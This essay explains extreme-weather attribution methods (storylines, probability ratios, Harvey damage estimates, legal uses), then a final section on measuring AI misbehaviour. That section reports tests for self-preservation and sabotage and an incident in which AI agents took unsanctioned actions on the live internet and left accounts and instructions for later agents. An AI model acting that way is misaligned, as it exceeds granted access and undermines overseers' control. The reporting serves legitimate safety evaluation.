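A statistically insignificant result also doesn't show that climate change had no effect. For the 2022 floods in Pakistan, the statistical results were highly uncertain. According to Otto and colleagues, the study still concluded that climate change had made the heaviest five-day rainfall more intense, by up to 50% in some models, because future projections and the physics of moister air both supported an increase. Neither argument held for the 60-day rainfall total, so the study relied on earlier research, which supported an increase but could not quantify it.

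## What changes when the weather pattern is held fixed?

An intensity change at a fixed return period compares equally rare events, which may come from quite different weather. Researchers can instead recreate one storm or high-pressure system in a cooler world and measure how much milder it would have been. The result is a conditional intensity change, which is the amount warming added to the event given its weather pattern. The figure of 20–38% more rain in Hurricane Harvey is an example.

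### The storyline approach

Climate scientists call such a replay a storyline. They set up a model to reproduce the event, then run it again with cooler conditions at the start or at the edges of the simulated region. Shepherd (2016), in *A Common Framework for Approaches to Extreme Event Attribution*, contrasts this with frequency attribution, which treats natural variability as noise. A storyline study also examines natural variability as one of the causes of the event. Shepherd argues that both approaches fit into one framework and differ in how many of the circumstances they hold fixed.

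*Environmental catastrophes, climate change, and attribution* (Lloyd and Shepherd, 2020) compares the approach to a forensic investigation. The investigator asks which factors led to the event, how climate change might have contributed to each, and how further warming could make a similar event worse.

Supporters prefer storylines partly because frequency studies can miss real effects. A frequency study starts by assuming that humans had no influence. If the data are noisy, or if climate models represent the weather pattern poorly, the study may fail to reject that assumption even though the evidence for warming as a whole is overwhelming. *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem*, by Buschow, Friederichs and Hense, traces this criticism to the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth, who made it in 2011 and again with colleagues in 2015.

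Scientists are also much surer about heat and moisture than about winds. Climate models consistently project that all land areas will warm, but they may differ on whether a storm track or a persistent high will become more or less common. Lloyd and Shepherd illustrate the problem with the Thames Valley floods of winter 2013–14. A stuck jet stream steered one storm after another over the same places, though no single storm brought especially intense rain. The team that modelled the floods had to assume how much of the sea's warmth was due to humans. Depending on the assumption, climate change either had no discernible effect on the jet stream or made it more likely to get stuck. The number of properties at risk of flooding rose or fell accordingly. Lloyd and Shepherd suggest treating each assumption as a separate storyline.

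A fixed threshold can also group together different kinds of weather. A temperature that once required an atmospheric block may become more common and occur without one, and then it might not come with the drought and stagnant air that made the original heatwave so harmful.

Lloyd and Shepherd acknowledge that investigators who use this approach to study a single event may overlook a relevant cause, which makes them more likely to report an effect that isn't there.

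### What a replay leaves out

A replay begins with the weather pattern already in place, so it can't show whether warming changed how often the pattern occurs. This is the main objection to storylines. If warming made a certain kind of blocking pattern half as common, the replay would still measure only the extra heat.

In either climate, the chance of getting both the pattern and the extreme is the chance of the pattern multiplied by the chance of the extreme when the pattern occurs. Dividing the factual chance by the counterfactual one gives the link that Buschow, Friederichs and Hense derive from Bayes' theorem:

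PR(pattern and extreme) = PR(pattern) × PR(extreme, given the pattern)

The last term is the conditional probability ratio. A study that reports only this term in effect assumes that the pattern's own ratio is 1.

In a constructed example, one kind of high-pressure system occurs in 20% of summers in the counterfactual climate, and only this system can bring 40°C. When it occurs, the summer's highest temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 36°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. Warming raises the mean to 37.5°C. The chance of reaching 40°C in such a summer therefore rises from 2.3% to 10.6%, a conditional ratio of 4.6. In a replay of any one heatwave, warming would add 1.5°C. The table shows how the overall result changes if the system also becomes more or less common.

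| Summers with the system today | Pattern ratio | Conditional ratio | Overall ratio for 40°C | Conditional intensity change | Intensity change at equal rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 4.6 | 7.0 | +1.5°C | +2.0°C |
| 20% | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | +1.5°C | +1.5°C |
| 10% | 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.3 | +1.5°C | +0.8°C |
| 4.3% | 0.22 | 4.6 | 1.0 | +1.5°C | 0 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 | +1.5°C | −0.6°C |

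In the third row, the system has become rarer and each occurrence hotter, and the net effect is still more heat. In the last row, every heatwave is 1.5°C hotter, so someone who lived through one could fairly blame warming for the extra heat. But the system has become so rare that the city is half as likely to reach 40°C as before. If other patterns could also bring 40°C, the overall ratio would need a term for each of them.

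Holding the weather pattern fixed leaves out any effect of climate change on how likely the pattern is to occur. The size of that effect is hard to estimate because weather records contain few close matches to any one pattern.

### Why conditional results are often stronger

Holding the pattern fixed removes much of the natural variation that obscures the effect of warming. Buschow, Friederichs and Hense show this with two linked bell curves, one for the pattern and one for the temperature. If their correlation is ρ and warming does not affect the pattern, conditioning on an average pattern divides the logarithm of the probability ratio by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.8, a ratio of 3 becomes about 21. These ratios are for days at a given temperature, not at or above it.

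They then applied the idea to central European summers, using eight climate models and an index of how much blocking each summer had. On temperature alone, only three summers after 1990 (2003, 2007 and 2010) reached a ratio of 3, which they treat as substantial evidence of human influence. Once they took blocking into account, more than half did. The summer of 2014 was only a little over 1°C warmer than the 1961–1990 average, but it had so little blocking that even this warmth would have been very unlikely without human influence. For 2006, however, the ratio fell because strong blocking explained much of the heat.

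Holding circumstances fixed lowers the estimated effect of warming if warming helped cause those circumstances. Suppose researchers ask how much more likely warming made a hot August, given that July was also hot. July was hot partly because of warming, so holding its temperature fixed removes some of the effect they want to measure. With the same correlation of 0.8 and equal warming in both months, a probability ratio of 3 would fall to about 1.8.

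Researchers can force a weather pattern to occur in a model replay, or search past weather for times when it occurred naturally. The two methods give the same ratio only if the pattern and the extreme have no causes in common. For example, if dry soil both encouraged a block and made the heat worse, naturally blocked days would tend to have dry soil, and researchers who searched past weather would attribute some of the soil's effect to the block.

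### Similar days in the past

The search method uses circulation analogues, which are past days with nearly the same pressure pattern as the event. *Attributing the occurrence and intensity of extreme events with the flow analogue* (Noyelle, Faranda and colleagues, 2025) obtains both measures this way for the heatwave of 25 July 2019 in north-western Europe.

1. They compared that day's pressure pattern with summer days from 1950 to 2021 and kept the 72 closest matches, at least five days apart.
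2. At each place on the map, they fitted a line relating the temperature on those 72 days to the average temperature of Europe. The slope multiplied by Europe's warming since 1950 gives the conditional intensity change.
3. They used the line to adjust all 72 temperatures to a single climate, and fitted a bell curve that allows for some skew.
4. They shifted the curve to the climates of 1950 and 2019 and divided the two chances of reaching the observed temperature.

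At one example location, the heatwave was about 4.5°C hotter than it would have been in 1950 and about 100,000 times as likely. The probability ratio is far less certain than the temperature change. None of the 72 days was as hot as 25 July 2019, even after the adjustment, so the ratio depends on the extreme tail of the fitted curve. A theorem supports the choice of curve for yearly maxima, but none does for days with a similar pressure pattern. Noyelle and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the intensity change instead of the ratio.

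They also partly address the objection about frequency by counting the matches in each decade. They found no significant trend for the heatwave, or for the windstorm and rainstorm they also studied. But 72 matches over 72 years is only about ten per decade, so a moderate change in the pattern's frequency could easily go undetected. The method fails for an event whose pattern has no good match in the record.

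When Noyelle and colleagues analysed the same heatwave unconditionally, using the hottest day of each summer, both measures were lower. For heavy rain in the Italian Alps in October 2021, the analogues suggested slightly less rain and the yearly maxima slightly more, although neither result was significant. The researchers say it isn't clear which method to prefer when the two disagree. They suspect that too few past days matched the smaller-scale features that produce intense rain.

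Such disagreements need not mean that either result is wrong. In the conference talk *Unconditional apples and conditional oranges*, Buschow (2025) argued that conditional and unconditional intensity changes are fundamentally incomparable in some cases and can reasonably be compared only in special ones. In one such special case in the constructed example, the system is as common as before and the two intensity changes agree at 1.5°C, because only that system brings extreme heat and warming shifts its temperatures evenly. In every other row, the replay and the comparison at equal rarity give different intensity changes for the same climate.

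Some researchers now use both kinds of method on the same event. *A Multimethod Attribution Analysis of Spain's 2024 Extreme Precipitation Event* (Barriopedro, Jiménez-Esteve and colleagues, 2025) applies both to the rain and floods that killed 237 people in Spain.

### The Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021

In late June 2021, a blocking high-pressure system stalled over the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6°C, 4.6°C above the previous Canadian record. An estimated 619 people died from the heat in British Columbia alone.

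Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) report World Weather Attribution's peer-reviewed result in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*. They compared the hottest day of each year, averaged over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, without holding the weather pattern fixed. In 2021 that day reached 39.7°C, and the previous record was 34.0°C. Combining observations with 21 climate models, they concluded that climate change had made such a day about 2°C hotter and at least 150 times as likely.

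Leach, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts*, built on ordinary weather forecasts that had predicted the heatwave more than a week ahead. They reran the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with carbon dioxide at its pre-industrial level and with human-caused warming removed from the ocean. They also ran a warmer version with the same changes in the opposite direction.

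The start date determines how much of the weather the forecast holds fixed. A forecast that starts three days before the heatwave already includes most of the conditions that produced it, so it works much like a storyline. One that starts on 1 May fixes only the state of the ocean and atmosphere on that date, and the summer's weather can develop in many ways. The table gives the results with their uncertainty ranges.

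| Estimate | Intensity change | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| World Weather Attribution, no fixed pattern | +2.0°C (1.2 to 2.8) | at least 150 |
| Forecasts, all start dates combined | +1.3°C (0.7 to 1.6) | 8 (2 to 50) |
| Forecast from 1 May | +1.2°C (0.8 to 1.6) | 5 (2 to 9) |
| Forecast from 11 days ahead | +0.7°C (0.1 to 1.3) | |
| Forecast from 3 days ahead | +1.5°C (1.3 to 1.7) | |

The three-day forecast has the narrowest range because the weather has little time to diverge, but it needs the largest correction because the air does not fully adjust to a cooler ocean within a few days. Leach and colleagues therefore scaled the results up to match the full 1.6°C of warming over the world's land. The heatwave's response grew in proportion to land warming in all their forecasts, which supports the correction for this event but not necessarily for others.

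The two studies roughly agree on intensity. Their ranges overlap, and in both, warming accounts for a small part of the heat. The peak was about 7°C above that of a typical year, so 1.3°C of warming is just under a fifth of the anomaly, a share similar to that in Russia in 2010. The two studies' frequency estimates differ by a factor of almost 20 or more.

Holding the weather fixed does not explain this gap. Leach and colleagues found that the ratio fell as they started the forecasts earlier, which fixed less of the weather. The 1 May forecast is the most similar to World Weather Attribution's study, yet its ratio of 5 is even further from 150.

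Under the conversion rule, dividing the logarithm of the ratio by the intensity change gives the steepness of the tail, which is about 1.6 per degree for the combined forecasts and at least 2.5 per degree for World Weather Attribution. Warming of 2.0°C would give a ratio of about 25 with the forecasts' steepness, and 1.3°C would give about 26 with World Weather Attribution's. The forecasts' smaller intensity change and gentler tail therefore each account for roughly half of the gap between the two ratios on a logarithmic scale.

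The tails differ because the studies had different evidence about such extreme heat. When Philip and colleagues fitted a GEV to the years before 2021, its upper limit was about 35.5°C, so the heatwave would have been impossible even in today's climate. The fit they used included 2021 and made the heatwave roughly a 1,000-year event, with a lower bound of 100 years. Several of their climate models still gave infinite ratios. Leach and colleagues argue that their forecast model has an advantage because it can simulate the actual combination of causes instead of extrapolating from milder heatwaves with different causes. That holds for the forecasts made 11 days ahead or less, some of which reached the observed temperature. None of the runs from 1 May did, so the ratio of 5 also depends on an extrapolated tail.

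The forecasts may also understate the shift. Leach and colleagues left the soil as it was and did not remove the effects of other greenhouse gases or aerosols. If warming had already dried the soil, the "pre-industrial" forecast still included some of the effect of warming. They also used only one forecast model, so any error in its response to warming would affect all their results.

Both studies offer some evidence on whether warming made the pattern itself more common. Philip and colleagues found that about 1% of June and July days since 1948 had a pressure pattern closely resembling that of 28 June 2021, and that this share had not changed. They concluded that the circulation was probably not exceptional, although the temperatures were. Leach and colleagues inferred from the steady response across start dates that warming mainly heated the event as it developed and did little to make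 the preceding conditions more likely, though they call for more research. If they are right, the pattern's ratio is close to 1 and the conditional results need little correction. However, a plume of moist air from the tropical western Pacific also contributed to the event, releasing heat as its water condensed. Comparing pressure patterns can't show whether blocks and plumes now coincide more often.

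## Which measure do planners, courts and damage estimates need?

The National Academies advised in 2016 that the choice of measure should depend on how the harm arises. The change in frequency matters when harm begins at a fixed threshold, such as the temperature at which a crop's yield starts to fall. The change in intensity matters when engineers must design a structure to withstand the event with a given return period.

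In a constructed example, a crop fails in any year that reaches 40°C. The hottest day of the year follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C, and warming has raised its mean from 36°C to 37.2°C. The yearly chance of failure rises from 2.3% to 8.1%, so a farmer who used to lose one harvest in 44 years now loses one in 12. The farmer needs to know this change in frequency before buying insurance or switching crops. The 1.2°C change in intensity is less useful, because it doesn't show how close ordinary summers come to 40°C and because further heat makes no difference once the crop is dead.

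An engineer sizing a drainage pipe for the 100-year rainstorm needs the change in intensity instead. Suppose this storm used to bring 200 mm and warming has added 10%, so the new pipe has to cope with 220 mm. If the tail is a power law with an exponent of 8, the probability ratio is 2.1, but the engineer couldn't work out the 220 mm from that ratio alone.

Once the pipe is built, however, its capacity is a fixed threshold. A pipe built for 200 mm now overflows once in 47 years on average instead of once in 100, and its chance of overflowing at least once in 50 years has risen from 39% to 66%. The owner needs those odds to decide whether to replace the pipe, and needs the new size only after deciding to replace it. In both cases the owner also needs a projection, since the pipe must work in a warmer climate than today's.

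Dessler accepts that governments and insurers may focus on probability, but he thinks magnitude makes most evaluations of impacts clearer. Hurricane Harvey is a good test of that view because researchers have estimated the cost of its damage using both measures.

### Two bills for Hurricane Harvey

Hurricane Harvey stalled over the Houston area in late August 2017 and flooded more than 154,000 buildings and 600,000 cars. Two papers estimate the damage due to climate change at $67 billion and $13 billion. The climate scientist Michael Wehner co-wrote both.

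Frame, Wehner and colleagues (2020) used frequency attribution in *The economic costs of Hurricane Harvey attributable to climate change*. One earlier study had found that climate change made rainfall like Harvey's 3 times as likely, and another had found 5 times. They averaged the two to get a ratio of 4, which gives a FAR of 0.75. They put the direct damage at $90 billion, midway between the reinsurance industry's $85 billion and the EM-DAT disaster database's $95 billion. Multiplying the damage by the FAR gave $67 billion attributable to climate change, with a range of $30 billion to $72 billion. NOAA's damage figure of $125 billion would have given about $94 billion.

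Wehner and Sampson (2021), in *Attributable human-induced changes in the magnitude of flooding*, started from the extra rain.

1. They averaged the same two rainfall studies in the same way and got a best estimate of 19% more rain.
2. They ran a flood model of Houston with the five days of rain that fell, and again with 84% of that amount, which is what remains without the extra 19%.
3. They compared the areas under more than 20 cm of water, roughly the depth at which homes begin to suffer damage. Climate change had enlarged the area by 14%.
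4. They assumed that property was spread evenly over the flooded area and that greater depth did no further damage. The cost was then 14% of $90 billion, or $13 billion.

The last step slightly overstates the result, because the 14% appears to be an increase over the smaller, counterfactual flood, as the paper's figures for water volume are. If so, the increase is 14/114, or 12%, of the actual flood, which comes to about $11 billion.

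Wehner and Sampson set the two methods side by side for several estimates of the extra rain.

| Estimate | Extra rain | Extra flooded area | Cost from flooded area | Probability ratio | Cost from FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 6% | $5bn | 1.5 | $30bn |
| Best | 19% | 14% | $13bn | 4 | $67bn |
| High | 38% | 29% | $26bn | 8 | $79bn |

Even the highest flooded-area estimate is below the lowest FAR estimate, so uncertainty about the rain does not explain the gap. The two methods assume different counterfactuals. Multiplying by a FAR of 0.75 assumes that three out of four such storms would have cost nothing without climate change, whereas the flood model assumes that the same storm would have brought less rain.

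Suppose that four storms of at least Harvey's size strike over some long period, and each costs $90 billion. Without the extra rain, on average only one of the four would still reach Harvey's size. The other three would still be enormous storms, each costing around $79 billion on the flood model's figures, but the FAR calculation puts their cost at zero.

Frame and colleagues write that researchers should, in principle, estimate the damage with and without climate change from a damage function, which relates cost to the size of the event. They lacked separate figures for houses, roads and other types of property, so they used the FAR as a substitute. They defended this partly because flood damage rises roughly in proportion to depth, up to 2 or 3 metres. But proportional damage supports the smaller estimate. The volume of floodwater rose by 19%, so if the damage also rose by 19%, climate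 change added about $14 billion.

A ratio of 4 from 19% more rain implies a power-law tail with an exponent of 8, since 1.19⁸ is about 4. The two methods would agree only if damage also grew with the eighth power of rainfall, so that removing the extra rain removed three quarters of the damage. In the flood model, the flooded area grew with roughly the 0.75th power of rainfall.

It is therefore defensible to say that climate change quadrupled the chance of a $90 billion loss, but not that it caused $67 billion of Harvey's damage. Wehner and Sampson consider the first claim fully consistent with their own estimate.

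### What the smaller bill could miss

The $13 billion estimate assumes that property was spread evenly. Smiley and colleagues report that the number of flooded properties rose by a larger percentage than the rainfall, while Wehner and Sampson found that the flooded area rose by a smaller percentage than the rainfall. Both could be right if many homes stand in low places where water collects. In the flood model, 38% more rain enlarges the flooded area by 52% in the hard-hit neighbourhoods of South Houston and Pasadena. If all of Harvey's damage had followed that pattern, the estimate would be about $31 billion, still less than half of $67 billion.

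The flood model also takes the storm as given, so, like every replay, it cannot show whether warming changed how often such storms occur. If warming had doubled the number of stalled hurricanes, half of them would not have happened without it, and the average cost due to warming would be about $51 billion per storm. If warming had made them 20% rarer, each remaining storm would cost more, but the total damage from such storms would have fallen. Wehner and Sampson cite evidence that hurricanes in the North Atlantic and North Pacific have moved more slowly since 1949. Nobody knows whether warming is the reason, and Harvey's stall was a rare and different phenomenon.

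The choice of method changes how Harvey compares with economic models of climate change. Frame and colleagues used one such model, DICE, to estimate that climate change costs the United States about $21.3 billion a year. Harvey's $67 billion is more than three times that, while Wehner and Sampson's $13 billion is well below it. Wehner and Sampson argue that even their figure is too high to fit such models. $13 billion would be a large sum for one storm, but Frame and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad year is weak evidence about an annual average.

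### Why a little more wind does much more damage

Water caused most of Harvey's damage. Wind damage rises much faster than water damage as a storm gets stronger. The pressure of wind on a wall grows with the square of the wind speed, and the power the wind carries grows with the cube. Ordinary winds also leave buildings unharmed, so the damage depends on how far the wind exceeds what they can withstand.

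In a hypothetical example, winds below 90 km/h do no damage, and above that speed damage grows with the cube of the excess over 90. If climate change strengthens a hurricane's winds by 5%, from 180 to 189 km/h, the excess grows by 10%, from 90 to 99 km/h, and the damage grows by 33%. Frame and colleagues cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found a "very convex" relationship between wind speed and hurricane damage, meaning that each additional km/h adds more damage than the one before.

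The two methods give closer estimates when damage rises steeply with intensity. With the tail exponent of 10 from the earlier hurricane example, winds that are 5% stronger give a probability ratio of 1.6 and a FAR of 0.39. The share of damage attributed to climate change is then 25% under the intensity method (33/133) and 39% under the FAR method. For Harvey, the shares were 12% and 75%.

### One flood or many

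Using the FAR for damage is more reasonable over a long series of events. In a hypothetical example, a house floods whenever a storm brings more than 700 mm of rain. Climate change has added 19% to every storm's rainfall, so the house now floods once in 100 years instead of once in 400. Over 400 years it floods four times instead of once. Climate change is therefore responsible for three quarters of the losses, which matches the FAR of 0.75.

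The share of the loss caused by climate change differs from flood to flood. A 750 mm storm would have brought 630 mm without climate change and left the house dry, so climate change accounts for the whole loss. A 1,000 mm storm would have brought 840 mm and flooded the house anyway. Most of the land that Harvey flooded would also have flooded without climate change.

Ilan Noy, an economist who also co-wrote the $67 billion estimate, makes the same point in *Extreme Event Impact Attribution (EEIA) Workshop* (Noy, 2025), a set of slides for the National Academies. He says frequency measures can be used for impacts only when there are many similar events. He adds that intensity measures need damage functions, and he doubts that robust ones exist even for heatwaves.

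Newman and Noy (2023), in *The global costs of extreme weather that are attributable to climate change*, applied the FAR worldwide. They matched attribution studies to 185 events and multiplied each event's deaths and damage by its FAR. Climate change accounted for a net 60,951 deaths and $260.8 billion of damage, or 53% of the total damage. They then applied the average FAR for each type of event to all extreme weather recorded in EM-DAT between 2000 and 2019, which gave a cost of $143 billion a year. About $90 billion of this is the value assigned to lost lives. Moving the average FARs up or down by one standard deviation changes the annual cost to $228 billion or $58 billion.

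They considered using intensity and gave two reasons against it. Far more studies report a FAR, and damage functions differ between places, periods and types of event. For example, France's 2019 heatwave was hotter than that of 2003 in many places, yet fewer than 1,500 people died, compared with over 19,000 in 2003. In between, the country had introduced heat warnings and opened cool rooms in public buildings. A damage function fitted to the 2003 heatwave would have greatly overstated the deaths in 2019.

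Adding up many events does not remove every problem. In the example of the house, the FAR was calculated for the rainfall at which damage begins. Attribution studies usually calculate it for the size the event reached, and for heat the FAR is higher at larger sizes (in the Moscow example, 0.82 at 5°C above average and 0.44 at 1°C). If people begin to die at the lower temperature, applying the higher FAR to all the deaths overstates how many climate change caused. The error is in the same direction for every heatwave, so a larger sample does not cancel it out. Newman and Noy attribute 55,400 of the 70,000 or more deaths in the 2003 heatwave to climate change, which may be too high for this reason.

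Newman and Noy's sample also underrepresents storms, which cause over 60% of the recorded damage but make up only 8% of the attribution studies. They say they wanted to demonstrate a method, not to produce a definitive figure.

In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Callahan and Mankin (2025) chose intensity over frequency, arguing that the effects of climate on people are often nonlinear and can depend on how intense an event is, not on how probable it was. Their calculation covers the 111 fossil fuel and cement producers known as carbon majors. They use a simple climate model to estimate how much cooler the world would have been without a company's emissions. They then use statistical relationships to convert that into the temperature of the five hottest days of each year in each region, and a damage function to convert the temperature into lost income.

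The companies' emissions cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020 through extreme heat, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. In the counterfactual, the hot days in each of those years are slightly cooler. An intensity method can therefore produce the larger estimate, since $28 trillion over 30 years is more than $900 billion a year, over six times Newman and Noy's figure for all extreme weather. But Callahan and Mankin count income that people never earned, while Newman and Noy count deaths and destroyed property. The larger figure also depends heavily on the damage function, in which tropical regions lose more than one percentage point of growth for each extra degree on the hottest days.

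### "More likely than not"

Someone who sues over an injury usually has to show that it would not have happened without the defendant's actions. Callahan and Mankin explain that courts often split this question into general causation, whether a hazard can cause this type of harm (as asbestos can cause cancer), and specific causation, whether it caused this plaintiff's harm. For specific causation, some jurisdictions require only that the hazard more likely than not caused the harm.

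"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%. If a court accepts the FAR as the probability that an event would not have happened without climate change, the FAR must exceed 0.5, or equivalently, the probability ratio must exceed 2. The best estimate of the ratio for Harvey's rainfall is 4, which meets this standard, but the low estimate of 1.5 does not.

Under this test, a plaintiff with a loss of $10 million would recover nothing at a ratio of 1.9 and everything at 2.1, though few attribution studies are precise enough to distinguish these ratios. Proportional liability would avoid this jump by awarding $4.7 million and $5.2 million, respectively. Allen had this approach in mind in 2003. According to the National Academies, he gave a legal justification for applying the FAR to a single event, equating an uninsured loss with the cost of insuring against a similar one. If the risk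 has quadrupled, so has the fair premium, and three quarters of that premium is due to climate change. Callahan and Mankin warn that some jurisdictions have limited comparable theories of liability.

In a claim based on intensity, the plaintiff would accept that the storm might have come anyway and argue that the extra rain did the harm. The two tests can conflict for the house that floods above 700 mm. In a 1,000 mm storm with a ratio of 4, the owner passes the doubling test, although the house would have flooded without climate change. In a 720 mm storm to which climate change added 8%, the ratio might be only 1.5, so the owner would fail that test, even though the storm would otherwise have brought 667 mm and left the house dry. The intensity claim gives the right answer in both cases because it uses facts about the particular storm and house.

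Those facts are hard to establish for one address. Wehner and Sampson's maps show some neighbourhoods that would have flooded even without climate change and others that would have stayed partly dry. If climate change added 38% to the rain, large areas of South Houston would not have flooded without it, but if it added only 7%, the difference is mostly at the flood's edges. The flood model correctly identified 78% of the places that were wet, but its high-water marks were about a metre too low on average. It is accurate enough for estimating damage across a region, but it is weak evidence of whether water would have entered a particular house.

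The doubling test is much harder to pass when the defendant is one company. Callahan and Mankin attribute about 0.025°C of warming in 2020 to Chevron's emissions, out of more than 1°C. If all the warming made an event 4 times as likely and the tail is exponential, Chevron's share made it only about 1.04 times as likely (4^0.025). The ratio could be much larger for an event close to the upper limit of its tail. An intensity claim needs no such threshold, because a small contribution adds a small amount of heat and a damage function can convert that heat into a dollar loss. Callahan and Mankin estimate that Chevron's emissions caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses over 1991–2020. A court might still doubt that 0.025°C caused any one person's injury.

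An Oregon county has sued several fossil fuel companies over the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. World Weather Attribution's ratio of at least 150 easily passes the doubling test, as does the forecast-based estimate of 8, although that estimate's range starts at exactly 2. Both ratios measure the effect of all human influence, not the defendants' share. To use an intensity estimate, the county would have to show how much harm the extra 1.3°C to 2°C caused.

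*Climate change attribution and legal contexts* describes how storyline evidence was also used in a US case, *Juliana v. United States*. The plaintiffs claimed that the government was partly responsible for warming that had worsened extreme weather, and Kevin Trenberth testified for them using the storyline method.

Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that, by the spring of 2025, only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded and none of those had led to liability damages. Better science may not be enough to change this, because courts can reject a case for reasons that a probability ratio doesn't address. In 2018, a US court dismissed New York's case against five oil companies because it thought judges should not make climate policy.

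Lawyers disagree about how much the National Academies' 2026 report will help. Patrick Parenteau, an emeritus law professor in Vermont, expects it to be a "huge boost" for plaintiffs, according to Eos. Doug Kysar of Yale Law School told POLITICO only that it "might matter in litigation". Kysar's caution seems more justified, because the report is mainly about technical methods and contains no recommendations about how courts should use them.

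### Payments that need neither number

In 2022, governments agreed to set up a fund to help vulnerable developing countries with loss and damage from climate change. In *How can event attribution science underpin financial decisions on Loss and Damage?*, Coumou, Arias and colleagues (2024) argue that a sound physical reason to think that warming worsens a type of event should be enough for the fund's emergency payments, without requiring a probability ratio or an intensity change.

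Their main reason is fairness, because large parts of the tropics and the southern hemisphere lack the rainfall records that a quantitative study needs. A country with few weather stations could therefore lose out on compensation to a country with many, even if warming had affected both equally. They compare emissions to speeding, where a speeding driver who hits a pedestrian owes compensation whether or not the pedestrian could have avoided the car.

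A country needs numbers again when it decides how to spend the money. After a flood, it may have to choose between rebuilding in the same place with better warnings and moving homes elsewhere. Coumou and colleagues recommend using storylines to estimate how much worse warming made the event, and statistical methods to estimate how its return period has changed. They also suggest searching large sets of simulations for similar but more severe events, because the latest flood may not be the worst a town could face.

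### Which wording do people understand?

Advice on wording differs. Climate Central's guidance on statements about climate change and extreme weather allows for both intensity and likelihood. The National Academies suggested in 2016 that people would find ratios familiar from health news, such as reports that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer. Dessler prefers degrees and percentages. These are judgements about what readers will understand, not results from experiments.

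Readers can misunderstand both wordings. A ratio alone doesn't tell them how often to expect such heat, and "2°C hotter" may make them think of the barely noticeable difference between a 20°C day and a 22°C day. To compare the wordings, researchers could randomly assign people to read about the same heatwave in one form or the other, then ask how often they expect such heat and how much of the harm they blame on climate change. A third group could read the return periods, such as "once in 400 years before, once in 100 years now", which give both the ratio and the rarity.

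## How are the frequency and severity of AI misbehaviour measured today?

Weather stations record the temperature every day, including ordinary days, so researchers can work out both how hot an extreme day was and how rare it was. Researchers can rarely work out both severity and frequency from records of AI misbehaviour. To calculate frequency, they need the exposure, the number of opportunities for the event, such as test runs or hours of use. To measure severity, they need a severity grade, a level on an ordered scale of how harmful an AI system's action was or could have been.

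Testers know the exposure because they decide how many runs to do, but they also choose the situations. Reports from everyday use cover situations that arose on their own, but they usually include no count of the times when nothing went wrong.

### Tests that score every run

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released two automated testing tools in 2025. One of them, Petri, uses one AI model to play the user and simulate the surroundings of the model under test, and another to act as a judge. Anthropic's example scoring uses three scales from 0 to 1, for concerning behaviour, deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, includes more than 170 scenarios.

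Petri searches for unexpected kinds of misbehaviour, while Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a known kind occurs. A researcher describes a behaviour, and AI models write scenarios meant to bring it out, run them on the model under test, and score each run from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score 7 or more. Bloom can also report the average score. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage on instruction, with three sets of 100 runs for each model and behaviour.

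The elicitation rate is an exceedance probability with a threshold of 7. In the constructed example below, each model has 100 runs.

| Model | Scores | Share at 7 or more | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 runs at 1, 10 runs at 10 | 10% | 1.9 |
| B | 90 runs at 1, 10 runs at 7 | 10% | 1.6 |
| C | 10 runs at 1, 90 runs at 2 | 0% | 1.9 |
| D | 100 runs at 6 | 0% | 6.0 |

The rate can't distinguish A from B, although A's worst runs are at the top of the scale. It also counts no misbehaviour by D, although D showed the behaviour to a moderate degree in every run. The average can't distinguish A, which occasionally behaves very badly, from C, which never scores above 2. It also treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, which may not be true of an ordered scale. Publishing the number of runs at each score would avoid these problems.

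Small errors by the judge affect the two measures differently. Rescoring one run in 100 from 6 to 7 raises the rate by a full percentage point but the average by only 0.01. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judge models with human scores on 40 transcripts. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores and agreed with them most often at the two ends of the scale. GPT-5 often gave different scores when it judged the same transcript again.

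Neither measure shows how much harm the behaviour would do. One of the four behaviours is a model's tendency to favour itself when choosing between options, and a score of 9 for that is presumably less serious than a 9 for sabotage. The elicitation rate also doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the scenarios are designed to provoke it and the simulated user keeps trying until it appears or the run reaches its limit.

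Scores also depend on which model plays the simulated user. Gupta and colleagues gave one model a hidden instruction to become increasingly peppy and compared it with the same model without the instruction. The scores differed by about six points with most simulated users, but by only one with GPT-5. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to publish the configuration alongside any Bloom result.

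### What counts as one event?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a command line. In July 2026 it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It left internet access on so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. A breakdown by model can be calculated from the report's figures.

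| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall rate of 8% depends on how many runs each model had. Mythos 5's rate is about seven times Sol's, but Sol had only one bad run, and a second would have halved that ratio. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Counting the runs separately is a little like counting each hot day of one heatwave as a new event.

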